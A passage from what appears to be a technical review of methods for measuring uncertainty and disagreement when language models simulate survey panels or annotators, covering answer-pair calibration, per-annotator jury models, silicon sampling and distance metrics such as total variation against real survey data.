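The second experiment used synthetic language. A small model answered requests for information about a digit of pi. Many true answers were possible, such as saying that the digit is even or spelling it out, so a statement could have a low probability just because there were other ways to reply. Johnson and colleagues divided each statement's probability by the probability the model gave it after seeing that same statement as a first answer, and called the ratio the model's confidence.

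Training on pairs of answers encourages calibration but doesn't ensure it. The model had not learned digit 2,506. It gave a confidence of 0.094 to the statement that the digit is spelled S-E-V-E-N, close to the one-in-ten chance of guessing a digit, and 0.53 to the statement that the digit is even, close to one in two. For digit 236, which it had learned, its confidence in correct statements was close to 1. In theory, the share of false statements should be no more than 1 minus the confidence, and over 120 statements about each of the first 3,000 digits it was usually slightly below that limit. But a few malformed statements had confidences of 10,000 or more, which is impossible for a calibrated model. On the image task, overfitting sometimes produced negative variances, and the researchers had to add a penalty against them.

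In the third experiment, a model learned to cross a grid by imitating experts who knew which patch of a frozen lake was unsafe. The model could see the patch only half the time. Each training pair contained two expert routes around the same patch. When the patch was hidden, the researchers rejected any route whose confidence differed from 1 by more than 0.05, which left only routes that avoided the lake. When the patch was visible, the model crossed the ice much as the experts did, although the threshold also ruled out some safe routes.

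The hidden patch resembles the slang word in the unanimous question because the experts share information that the model lacks. Their answers are therefore correlated in a way that the question alone doesn't explain.

### More than two answers per question

Two answers per question determine only the mean and variance of the share of people who approve. Suppose that everyone approves on a sixth of the questions in some group, nobody approves on another sixth, and people split evenly on the rest. The average share is 1/2 and the variance is 1/12, the same as in a second group where every share is equally likely, so no number of answer pairs could distinguish the two groups. Ten answers per question could, because all ten panelists would approve on 16.7% of questions in the first group and 9.1% in the second.

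*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to any number of answers. Its model predicts a mixture of opinion distributions (a second-order distribution), and it is higher-order calibrated if the questions that receive a given mixture have true opinion distributions in those proportions. In that case, the estimated disagreement, E[H(θ)], equals the average entropy of those questions' true opinion distributions, and the estimated ignorance equals the average divergence of those distributions from their mean.

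In practice a developer has only k answers per question, which approximate the opinion distribution. For yes/no questions, the error in the mixture is at most the standard error of an evenly divided panel of k people, which is 16 percentage points for ten people and 7 for 50. But two answers are enough if the developer measures disagreement by variance instead of entropy.

The simpler of the paper's two training methods does not change the original model. The developer groups questions that receive similar predictions, samples questions from each group, collects k answers to each sampled question, and uses the observed vote shares as the second-order distribution for the whole group.

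On CIFAR-10H, the average error in estimated disagreement, in natural-log units, was 0.501 with one label per image, 0.307 with two, 0.158 with five, 0.088 with ten and 0.026 with 50. An ensemble had an error of 0.308, about the same as two labels. On FER+, a larger set of face images, each labelled for emotion by ten people, the error fell from 0.615 with one label to 0.349 with two, 0.139 with four and 0.041 with ten. The other method, retraining the network to predict several labels at once, still had an error of 0.355 with four.

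Much of the error at small k arises because small samples underestimate entropy on average. If a population is evenly divided, two answers match half the time, so treating each pair as an opinion distribution gives an average entropy of 0.5 bits instead of 1. Ahdritz and colleagues treated the ten labels per face as the true distribution, which also underestimates entropy, so their ten-label result makes the method look more accurate than it is.

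### How far the guarantees go for a panel

All these guarantees hold only on average over questions that the simulator treats alike. Suppose a simulator can't distinguish split questions from unanimous ones and sees equal numbers of both. It will report a variance of about 0.125, or a standard deviation of 35 points, for all of them. That is correct for the group, but far too high for the split questions and too low for the unanimous ones. A simulator that ignored the question entirely and always reported the overall average and variance would be perfectly second-order calibrated. Similarly, a 95% interval can fail on every question about religion if those make up less than 5% of the total. A developer needs to check important topics separately, and to check whether the reported variance differs enough between questions to be useful.

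Some weaker checks would miss even errors that affect a whole group of questions. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes "epistemic calibration", which can be tested with one answer per question. It requires only that, among the questions for which a model predicts a given second-order distribution, the frequency of approval matches that distribution's mean. A simulator would therefore pass if it predicted Beta(500,500), which implies a near-even split on each question, for 100 questions when panelists unanimously approved 50 and unanimously rejected the other 50.

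It is easy to collect answers that aren't independent. Suppose people are evenly divided on a question, but the second panelist copies the first in one pair out of ten. Both then approve 27.5% of the time, and the formula gives a standard deviation of 16 points even if the simulator's predicted share is exactly right. Reddit voters who read earlier verdicts could produce this effect. The extreme case is a developer who has only one answer per question and enters it twice. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025), which extends pair prediction to numerical answers, proves that a model trained on such duplicates recovers only total uncertainty.

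The two panelists also have to be separate random draws from the whole population the developer cares about. Otherwise, the formula can show uncertainty that the simulator doesn't have. Take the population split equally between people under forty, 90% of whom approve, and everyone else, 90% of whom disapprove. If both answers to a question always come from the same age group, and the simulator isn't told which, both panelists approve 41% of the time. The formula then gives a standard deviation of 40 points for the share who approve, even though that share is exactly one half.

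Most panels already have the data for this. Ten answers to one question contain 45 different pairs, and a developer can draw a new pair at each training step, as Johnson and colleagues did with their images. Ahdritz and colleagues list the choice between collecting more answers per question and asking more questions as an open problem. For deciding when to consult people, it seems better to start with two answers to each of many varied questions, because the variance already shows how far off the simulator is likely to be.

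The guarantees also assume that new questions come from the same source as the training questions, and a pair predictor has no separate way to detect unfamiliar questions. Lail addresses this to some extent by making trust in an automated judge depend partly on how similar an item is to items that people have already labelled.

Moving a simulator to a new population breaks the assumption completely. A simulator trained on one country's answers may correctly report that a question splits that country evenly, with an interval of 7 points either way. If 80% approve in another country, the interval is wrong there, and the output doesn't show it. Pairs of local answers can reveal the problem. If every prediction were off by 30 points, the product of the two answers' differences from the prediction would average 0.09, and 100 questions would measure that average with a standard error of about 0.023.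 If the predictions were off by 10 points, the average would be only 0.01, and detecting the error would take thousands of questions.

*Wrong Together* (2026) uses 60 questions from international surveys in 12 countries. It fits corrections to simulated answers using human data from seven of the countries, then tests them on the other five. A developer could split the countries the same way to test a pair predictor's reported variance in countries it wasn't fitted to.

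### Signs of ignorance inside language models

Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting pairs of answers to fine-tune large language models, but their language experiment was synthetic. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) instead trains an emotion classifier on soft labels and estimates the classifier's ignorance from many plausible settings of its weights. Across 23 emotions, the rank correlation between estimated and actual annotator disagreement was 0.49 on validation data and 0.34 on test data. Learning collapsed when the ignorance estimate was used to choose which examples people should label next, but remained stable when examples were chosen by total uncertainty or at random.

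A language model's internal activity may already contain some information about whether its uncertainty comes from ignorance or from inherent variety in the text. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, looked for this information in models predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. The word after "Vänern is the largest lake in" is knowable, whereas "Vänern is" could continue in many ways. Since nobody knows the true probabilities for ordinary text, they used a larger model as a stand-in. They counted a 7-billion-parameter model's uncertainty as ignorance if a 65-billion-parameter model was confident, and as inherent variety if the larger model was uncertain too.

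They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read the smaller model's internal activations, to tell the two cases apart. On Wikipedia articles, a probe ranked a random knowable token above a random unknowable one 93% of the time, while ranking by the smaller model's own total uncertainty did so 54% of the time. The same probe scored 79% on computer code and 88% on question-and-answer forums. These figures exclude borderline tokens. Including them lowered accuracy from about 85% to 75%.

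They also tried a version of cheating that needs no extra training. They put a copy of the prompt, completed with one of the model's own guesses, before the original prompt and checked whether the model repeated the guess. The model should repeat it more readily when it lacks a fact than when many continuations are possible. The test scored 68% to 71% with the 7-billion-parameter model, 61% with a 30-billion-parameter one and barely above chance with Pythia, another family of models. Without extra training, a simulator's response to "one panelist approved" is therefore weak evidence of whether it lacks information.

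The larger model is a poor substitute for human answers when the subject is public opinion. If both models lack information about what people think of a new practice, both will be uncertain, and the method will count that uncertainty as inherent variety in people's answers. A probe for a panel simulator would need human answers as its standard, with at least two per question.

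## A simulated jury built from models of individual people

Training on pairs of answers treats panelists as interchangeable draws from a population. Another approach is to learn how each annotator (a person who labels data) tends to judge, predict everyone's answer to a new question, and count the votes. A developer can then see who disagrees as well as how many do. But the spread of predictions across people is easy to mistake for the simulator's own uncertainty, and counting votes can hide an error that affects every simulated person.

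### One output per annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, gave a language model a separate output layer for each annotator. The layers share one representation of the text, so what the model learns from one annotator's labels can help it predict another's. They trained and tested it mainly on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled for hate speech by at least three of 18 annotators. The majority vote of the 18 outputs matched the annotators' majority label better than a model trained directly on that label. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 59.5 out of 100, compared with 57.3. Eighteen separate models scored 53.5, probably because some annotators had labelled too few posts to train one.

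Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues reported the variance of the 18 predicted votes as the model's uncertainty. If a share v of these votes are yes, the variance is v(1 − v), which runs from 0 to 0.25. To support this measure, they showed that it tracked disagreement among real annotators more closely than standard uncertainty estimates did. But that is evidence that the outputs predict disagreement, which can be high even when more training would not improve the simulator.

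Every annotator who saw the post "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" called it hate speech, but only 8 of the model's 18 outputs did. The resulting variance of 0.247 is almost the maximum, and all of it came from the model's errors. The variance can also fail to reflect any of the model's uncertainty. If every output gave a post a 51% chance of being hateful, all 18 would count as yes votes and the variance would be zero.

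The paper suggests using the variance to decide when to withhold a prediction or send a post to human moderators. The variance averaged 0.049 when the model predicted the majority label correctly and 0.170 when it did not, so such a rule would catch many errors. But some of those errors are unavoidable, because the majority of three annotators often differs from the majority of a divided population. Sending those posts to moderators would mostly confirm that people disagree about them.

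### Drawing a jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) wanted to let developers choose whose judgments a classifier follows. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people on a scale from 0 to 4. Most of the 17,280 annotators rated about 20 comments, far too few to train a separate output layer for each of them.

The model works like a film recommender, which predicts one viewer's rating from the ratings of similar viewers. It represents the comment's text, the individual annotator, and the annotator's groups (such as gender, race and political affiliation) as lists of numbers called embeddings. A neural network combines these to predict the annotator's rating. The group embeddings draw on ratings from everyone in a group, while the individual embedding captures how one annotator differs from the rest. Unlike a film, a new comment has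 no ratings, so the model relies on its text.

To get a verdict, the developer specifies a jury, for example six women and six men. The software draws matching annotators at random, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this for 100 juries and takes the median of the 100 averages. A comment counts as toxic if that median is at least 1.

The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average. A standard classifier that gave everyone the same prediction was off by 0.90, and a version that knew only people's groups was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals. The standard classifier was much less accurate for Black annotators (an average error of 1.12) than for Asian ones (0.83), while the jury model's errors were 0.65 and 0.62. Gordon and colleagues also had 16 online moderators design juries, which on average reversed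 about 14% of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that divided annotators more than usual.

Gordon and colleagues call the share of juries that reach a different verdict a "direct measure of uncertainty". This share depends heavily on jury size. If 60% of the available annotators would call a comment toxic, about 25% of 11-person juries would have a majority for "not toxic", compared with 2% of 101-person juries. The population is split 60/40 in both cases, and the simulator has the same information about it. Comparing the 100 juries can't reveal a mistake in the annotator models either, because all the juries use the same predictions.

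Both systems are now several years old. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, explains that embeddings scale to thousands of annotators, while separate output layers do not. It lists DEM-MoE, which models combinations of demographic traits, among the later systems. *ACTOR* (2023) kept the separate layers and used the uncertainty of the group's combined prediction to choose which posts people should label next. It remained unclear whether that uncertainty would suit a different pool of annotators.

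*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition in which one task was to predict the distribution of labels and another was to predict a particular annotator's label. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) showed language models examples of an annotator's past labels and had them predict new ones. Adding up these individual predictions also gave competitive results in the distribution task.

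### Splitting the variance across panelists

Suppose a simulator gives panelist i a probability p_i of approving, and the average over the panel is p̄. The variance of a randomly chosen panelist's answer then has two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_i(1 − p_i) + variance of p_i across panelists.

The first part is uncertainty about each person's answer, and the second is predicted disagreement between people. Consider two juries of 100, each with an average prediction of 0.5:

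| Jury | Uncertainty about each person | Variance across panelists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every p_i is 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Half are 0.95 and half 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.2025 | 0.25 |

A single 50% prediction doesn't show whether the simulator is unable to distinguish between panelists, as in the first jury, or can identify 50 likely supporters and 50 likely opponents, as in the second.

The formula has the same form as the one for an unknown approval share, where the variance of θ measured ignorance. Here the variance is taken over different people, so it measures disagreement. A developer who treated the 100 models of people as 100 guesses at one right answer would conclude that the simulator's uncertainty about the second jury was very high, although its expected accuracy in predicting the votes is 95%.

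The first part is harder to interpret. A prediction of 0.5 for one panelist could mean that she answers inconsistently, approving today and disapproving next week, or that she has a firm opinion that the simulator can't predict. Either way, the prediction adds 0.25 to the average.

### Inconsistency, disagreement and ignorance

Lail separates three sources of variance in numerical ratings. Each annotator has a score they would settle on with unlimited care, and each rating they give is that score plus random noise. The variance of a new rating is the sum of the average variance of the noise within a person, the variance of the settled scores between people, and the judge's uncertainty about the average score.

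The same split works for yes/no answers. Let q_i be the share of times panelist i would approve if asked repeatedly. The approval share θ is then the average of the q_i. Within-person noise is the average of q_i(1 − q_i), between-person disagreement is the variance of the q_i, and ignorance is the variance of θ given the simulator's information. When the first two are also uncertain, the split uses their expected values.

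A simulator could predict 0.5 for everyone in any of these situations:

| What the simulator knows about the panel | Within-person noise | Disagreement | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers as if tossing a coin | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Opinions are firm and split 50 to 50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Opinions are firm and split 90 to 10, but either side could be the larger | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Opinions are firm and unanimous, but could go either way | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

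In the second situation, the simulator knows how the panel divides but not who is on which side. That is enough for a developer who only needs the approval share, but one who needs a particular person's opinion still has to ask that person. The variance across the p_i is zero here even though the panel is as divided as it can be, so zero variance doesn't mean that people agree.

To separate within-person noise, disagreement and ignorance, a developer has to take many questions that receive the same prediction and put each one to the same people twice, far enough apart that they forget their first answers. Within-person noise is half the rate at which people contradict themselves. Noise plus disagreement is half the rate at which two different people answer the same question differently, so subtracting the noise leaves the disagreement. If the average prediction is correct, the rest of the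 total variance is ignorance. In the 90-to-10 situation, nobody would contradict themselves and two different people would disagree 18% of the time, so noise would be 0, disagreement 0.09 and ignorance 0.16.

If each person answers only once, we can't tell noise from disagreement. Lail leaves the two combined because asking more people reduces neither, and deciding whether to consult the panel doesn't require separating them. The distinction matters more for choosing a policy. People with firm, opposing views may need a compromise, but if they are answering at random, they may need a clearer question instead.

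Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, checked simulated people by repeating questions. In their main survey, 622 Americans answered 14 policy questions, and most answered them again ten days later. The real respondents changed sides in 8.1% of cases, so within-person noise was about 0.04, including any real changes of mind. When the language model Qwen played these respondents, two answers from the same simulated person fell on opposite sides in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases, depending on the method. With another model, Gemma, most methods produced simulated people who changed sides less often than the real ones.

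Bang and colleagues measure a simulated person's reliability as the share of the variance that lies between people. This would be 81% for the jury with predictions of 0.95 and 0.05, and zero for the jury with 0.5 throughout. The measure treats all the remaining variance as inconsistency. As part of their remedy, they "sharpen" each simulated person's answers by raising the probabilities to a power and rescaling them, which at their chosen setting turns a 60% chance of approval into 94%. Sharpening makes sense for producing realistic respondents with stable opinions. But if the 60% came from the simulator's ignorance about that person, sharpening hides the ignorance without reducing it.

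### When all the simulated panelists are wrong together

Suppose a developer draws one vote from each of 100 simulated panelists whose p_i are all 0.5. If the draws are independent, about 50 panelists will approve, with a standard deviation of 5, and the chance of 90 or more approvals is less than one in a quadrillion. Yet the real panel might split 90 to 10, because the predictions could all be 0.5 for the same reason, such as a slang word missing from the training data.

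If the simulator can predict that the panel will split 90 to 10 but not in which direction, the correct standard deviation is about 40 votes. Drawing more simulated panelists understates the uncertainty even more. With 10,000 independent draws, the standard deviation falls to half a percentage point, although the extra draws add no information about the public.

A large panel is less informative the more correlated its votes are. If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, n votes are as informative about their common average as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. In the 90-to-10 example the correlation is 0.64, so 100 simulated panelists are less informative than two independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar loss from correlated errors in panels of language models that evaluate text.

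Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that taking the median of many juries protects against errors about a few jurors, but less so against errors that affect most or all of them. Their results suggest that such errors exist. For 550 comments with ten annotators each, the predicted average rating was off by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. If the errors about individuals had been unrelated, averaging ten predictions should have reduced the typical individual error of 0.61 to about 0.19. This comparison is rough because the 0.27 and 0.61 figures come from different sets of comments and the calculation assumes that errors follow a bell curve.

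A developer can test for shared errors with real answers from two people per question. The developer subtracts the simulator's prediction for each person from that person's answer, then multiplies the two differences. Over many questions, the products average about zero if the errors are unrelated, and more than zero if the simulator tends to be wrong about both people in the same direction. For example, if every prediction is 0.5 and the panels split 90 to 10, the average is 0.16. In the Jury Learning data, a comment with five ratings provides ten such pairs.

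To include shared ignorance in a simulation, the developer has to draw the unknown fact first, such as whether the slang word names something cruel, and then draw everyone's votes given that fact. Drawing each vote separately assumes that the word could mean something different to every panelist. If nobody can list the unknown facts, the developer still needs answers from real people to decide how much to widen the interval around the simulated result.

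### How well models know individuals

Recent evidence suggests that language models capture rather little about particular people. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators, who compared two chatbot responses and chose the first, the second or neither. One set of comparisons concerned harmlessness and the other helpfulness. A language model then predicted a person's choice from one to eight of that person's earlier judgments, sometimes with their spoken explanations or a log of their clicks and scrolling.

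| Prediction method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Model with no examples from the person | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Model with examples, average of 64 settings | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Recommended setting, with eight explained judgments | 58.1% | 55.8% |

Always guessing the person's most frequent answer did about as well as the average setting. On the comparisons where at least two of the three annotators agreed, this rule was right 50.2% of the time for harmlessness, against 49.0% for the models with examples, and 46.4% of the time for helpfulness, against 52.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

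The models did learn something about individuals, since their accuracy fell by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness when they were given somebody else's examples. He and colleagues also point out that the models were right about 36% of the time when a person departed from the majority. A rule that always follows the majority would get all of these cases wrong, but a random guess among three answers would be right 33% of the time, so this is weaker evidence than it appears. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better.

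It is also unclear how much better any model could do, because He and colleagues did not ask their annotators to repeat judgments, which they list as a limitation. Accuracy near 50% might be close to the maximum if people often change their answers, but if they rarely do, most of the errors come from missing information about the person.

A simulation can match the share of people who give each answer without reproducing the individual people. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested "silicon sampling", in which a language model answers a survey as a person with given demographic traits. They represented each respondent by their answers to 100 questions and measured the distance from each real person to the most similar simulated one. Their "respondent coverage gap" is the 95th percentile of these distances divided by the same percentile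 for distances between real people. A second sample of real people scores 1.00, and a higher number means the simulation leaves some people without a close match.

Six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on the World Values Survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on an American election survey. Drawing each answer independently, in proportion to how often real respondents gave it, did better, at 1.16 and 1.25, even though each simulated person's opinions are then unrelated. When Kumagae and Kaneko gave the language models the same advantage by correcting their answers to match the real proportions, the models' scores improved to 1.13–1.15 and 1.18–1.23, still well short of a real sample.

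Some models produced too many typical simulated respondents and left out unusual ones, while others produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real person. Checking each question's approval share can't detect either problem, because shuffling the answers to each question among the simulated people leaves every share unchanged.

These models had only demographic traits and a few of their own earlier answers, so a system like Jury Learning, which trains on what each person actually said, might still perform better. The mismatch may not matter to a developer who needs only the approval share, and predicting a group's answers directly avoids modelling its members. But a developer who composes a jury, or uses the variance across simulated panelists to measure disagreement, needs accurate individual predictions.

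## Simulated survey groups and the reward for a flat guess

A developer who needs only the share of people who approve can ask a language model about the group as a whole. The three common ways to get an opinion distribution from a model can give very different results. Researchers usually judge a distribution by its distance from real survey answers, but a simulator with no information about the population can also score well on this measure.

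### Token probabilities, role-played answers and stated percentages

To use token probabilities, the developer gives the model a survey question with lettered options, stops it just before it answers, and looks up the probability it assigns to each letter. If "A" has a probability of 65%, the developer predicts that 65% of people would choose A.

The spread of these probabilities is the model's uncertainty about its own next word. It may reflect disagreement among people, a lack of information, or a preference for certain letters. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey and found that all the models had a substantial bias involving the letter "A". When they averaged over different orders of the options to cancel this bias, the answers of models without chat training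 were close to evenly spread on every question. Real Americans divide almost evenly when asked their sex, but most answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year.

Token probabilities can be wrong even when the model has all the information it needs. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) asked a model to simulate a biased coin and told it the probability of heads. The token probability of "H" was often far from the number in the prompt.

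Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025), in *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, provide direct evidence that token probabilities reflect both human disagreement and the model's own ignorance. In all ten models they tested, which had up to 8 billion parameters, the entropy of the answer letters had a correlation of at least 0.5 with human disagreement on 2,998 survey questions. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, the same entropy tended to be higher when the model was wrong.

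With role-played answers, the developer asks the model to reply as one member of the group, repeats the request many times and counts the replies. The spread in the replies is variation between the model's own runs, and it depends on how the prompts describe the people and on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. A model that has no information about a question may vary its answer or give the same one every time.

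The developer can also ask the model for the percentages, for example "40% very important, 35% rather important, 15% not very important, 10% not at all important". This spread is meant to represent disagreement among the people in the population. But a model with no relevant information still has to write four numbers that add up to 100%. If it writes 25% for each, the developer can't distinguish this from a confident prediction that people are evenly divided.

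All three methods produce a single predicted distribution, with nothing to show how far the true shares might be from it.

### How much the methods differ

*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared token probabilities with stated percentages on the World Values Survey, using answers from 66 countries and regions. It measured spread by normalized entropy, which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if the answers are split evenly among all the options.

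The average for real people was 0.766. When the prompt named no country, three language models averaged between 0.83 and 0.87 with stated percentages and between 0.17 and 0.51 with token probabilities. The stated percentages were therefore somewhat too flat, and the token probabilities were far too concentrated on one or two options.

When the prompt asked for the views of a particular country, the two methods also disagreed about the most popular answer on 37% of questions. Neither was clearly better at identifying it. On a score that gives partial credit for choosing a neighbouring option, token probabilities got 0.75 to 0.81 and stated percentages got 0.77 to 0.81. But stated percentages were much closer to the human distributions overall, so their advantage came mostly from a more realistic spread.

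### What a distance score rewards

A common measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true shares for each answer. It equals the share of people who would have to change their answers to make the two distributions match. For a yes/no question, it is the gap between the predicted and true shares of people who say yes.

Three hypothetical simulators predict what share of people will approve. One has no information and always predicts 50%. Another is well informed but always misses the true share by 10 points. The third predicts that everyone will approve, which gets the majority right whenever more than half do.

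| True approval | Always predicts 50% | Misses by 10 points | Predicts 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |

The flat guess is perfect when people are evenly divided and very poor when they agree, although the simulator has no more information in one case than in the other. Comparing scores between populations is therefore risky. Suppose approval on every question is either 45% or 55% in one country and either 10% or 90% in another. The flat guess has an average distance of 0.05 in the first country, while the well-informed simulator has a distance of 0.10 in the second. A developer who compared these two scores would trust the wrong simulator.

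Total variation distance also fails to discourage reckless guesses. On the unanimous question, a prediction of 50% is always off by 0.5. A prediction of 100% is off by either 0 or 1, with equal probability, so it also averages 0.5. Squaring the distance would favour the cautious prediction, which would average 0.25, while the 100% prediction would still average 0.5.

The effect is large on real surveys. Meister and colleagues compared several predictions of how demographic groups would answer questions about politics, values and books:

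| Prediction | Average distance from human answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, stated percentages | 0.229 |
| Every option equally likely | 0.363 |
| GPT-4, token probabilities | 0.550 |
| Everyone gives the group's true most common answer | 0.712 |

Someone who knew the most common answer to every question, but assumed that everyone gave it, would score about half as well as someone who knew nothing and guessed that every answer was equally common.

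### Why Mongolia came second

Liu and colleagues ranked the 66 countries and regions by how well their answers matched the percentages in the output of OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model. Mongolia came second, behind the United States, although the model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text.

Their alignment score uses Wasserstein distance, which also measures how far people would have to move along an ordered scale. Moving someone from "very important" to "rather important" counts as one step, and moving them to "not at all important" counts as three. Dividing the distance by its largest possible value and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score where 1 is a perfect match.

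Mongolia scored well because its people's answers are spread almost evenly across the options. A flat guess would have scored 0.863 there, compared with 0.800 for the United States and 0.750 for Myanmar. The last column below shows how much of the flat guess's error the model eliminated:

| Country | Flat guess | OLMo's stated percentages | Error eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mongolia | 0.863 | 0.888 | 18% |
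| United States | 0.800 | 0.892 | 46% |
| Myanmar | 0.750 | 0.767 | 7% |

The raw scores for Mongolia and the United States are nearly identical, but the model did much better than a flat guess only for the United States.

The prompts for this ranking did not name a country, so the researchers compared one set of stated percentages with all 66 populations. The ranking therefore shows which populations resemble the model's default answers, not what the model knows about Mongolia. Second place was also Mongolia's most extreme result, since it ranked between 8th and 26th with the five other models that Liu and colleagues tested. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had already found the same pattern with token probabilities. Models seemed to best represent whichever groups gave the most evenly spread answers.

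### Scoring against the flat guess

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of human answers and gives a simulator 100 points for a perfect prediction and 0 for one only as good as a flat guess. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten scored below zero.

This correction works for a whole dataset but not for individual questions. If people are evenly split on a question, the flat guess has a distance of zero, and dividing by zero is impossible, so Hu and colleagues divide by the flat guess's average distance across the dataset. Suppose that half of a dataset's yes/no questions split people evenly and the other half get unanimous answers. The flat guess's average distance is 0.25, so it scores 100 on each split question and −100 on each unanimous one. The average score is zero, as intended, but a developer who looked only at the split questions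 would still see a perfect score.

It therefore helps to report results separately for questions people agree on and questions they don't. Hu and colleagues did this for 13 pairs of models, each a base model trained only to continue text and a version trained further to follow instructions. The instruction-trained versions scored up to 40 points higher where people mostly agreed, but lower where normalized entropy was above about 0.8. It's hard to say how much of the difference came from the training, because they used token probabilities for the base models and stated percentages for the others.

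### Too little variance in role-played samples

When models role-play survey respondents, their answers usually vary less than real people's, which Bang and colleagues call a consistent finding. Silicon sampling treats each reply as a random draw from the people who fit a description. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) questions this assumption, citing a 2024 experiment by Park, Schoenegger and Zhu in which GPT-3.5 gave the same or nearly the same answer every time to several nuanced questions.

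Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared role-played answers with stated percentages on 84 questions about US policy. They divided about 60,000 survey respondents into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender. For each group and question, GPT-4o-mini either answered 20 times as a single member of the group or stated what percentage of the group would choose each answer.

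The stated percentages were closer to the human answers than the role-played answers were in 77% of the 1,680 comparisons. They were slightly too spread out, with a standard deviation 0.042 above the human one on average. The role-played answers were much too uniform, with a standard deviation 0.423 below the human one, mainly because the model often gave the same answer all 20 times. Where nearly everyone in a group agreed, however, 20 identical answers could be closer to the human answers than percentages that overstated the disagreement.

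Twenty identical answers may reflect only the model's tendency to produce one answer, rather than a consensus. Even if the slang word in the unanimous question never appeared in its training data, the model could output "approve" 20 times out of 20.

Further training may make this worse. *Emulate or Estimate?* tested three pairs of base and further-trained models on 59 questions about economic issues. The average distance from human answers was 0.25 to 0.27 when base models played the respondents and 0.37 to 0.46 when the further-trained models did. A flat guess, which uses no information, scored 0.271. The further-trained models did worse than that even though the researchers had set a high temperature to encourage variety. These models also exaggerated the differences between groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, by a factor of about two. Percentages stated by Claude Opus 4.6 were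 closest to the human answers, at 0.142.

Newer models can have the same problem. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) had GPT-5.4 play each of 2,012 Singaporean survey respondents 30 times. The simulated averages were moderately accurate, but the simulated opinions varied too little, whether the model answered the survey in small pieces or all at once.

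Some of the narrowing comes from trying to predict individuals. If 70% of a population approves and the simulator can't predict which people do, its best guess for each person is "approve", so the simulated population is unanimous.

Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, found evidence for this explanation in a Taiwanese election survey. They gave three language models some of a person's answers and asked for the rest. The predictions varied less than the human answers, with a standard deviation on average 67% to 85% as large. A random forest, a standard statistical method, reached only 72% when trained on other respondents. The prompts included the population's answer shares, so the language models didn't need to guess how divided people were.

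The error also varied by question. The language models' standard deviations were less than half the human one on whether a strong leader should be able to ignore parliament, but two of the three models produced too much variation when asked whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China. Widening every distribution by the same factor would increase those two models' error on the Taiwan question.

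### Why blending and temperature don't separate the two

Liu and colleagues propose a compromise between token probabilities and stated percentages. Their blended distribution is a weighted average:

blend = w × token probabilities + (1 − w) × stated percentages.

For example, if the token probability of approval is 95% and the stated percentage is 45%, a weight w of 0.4 on the token probability gives a blend of 65%. They choose w to keep the blend close to the stated percentages, with a penalty if the blend's top answer differs from the answer with the highest token probability.

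On three other survey datasets and six models, the blend's top answer matched the model's own top answer 95.6% of the time, up from 71.6% for stated percentages, but the average distance from human answers rose from 28.8% to 33.8%. Liu and colleagues consider this a good trade because they give equal weight to matching the model's answers and matching people's. That may make sense if the model will later play these people in a simulation, but a developer who wants to know what a panel thinks has little reason to accept it.

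The blend's average normalized entropy was 0.73, close to the 0.75 for humans on these datasets. Yet it was further from the human answers, which shows that a simulator can have the right spread on average and still put that spread on the wrong answers or questions.

With the blend, Mongolia fell from second to tenth place for OLMo. Liu and colleagues see this as correcting the ranking. They show that a country's blended score usually predicted how well the models answered questions about everyday life there better than its stated-percentage score did. The comparison covered only 11 countries, not including Mongolia. Making a distribution less flat tends to lower its score for a country with evenly spread answers, whatever the model knows about that country.

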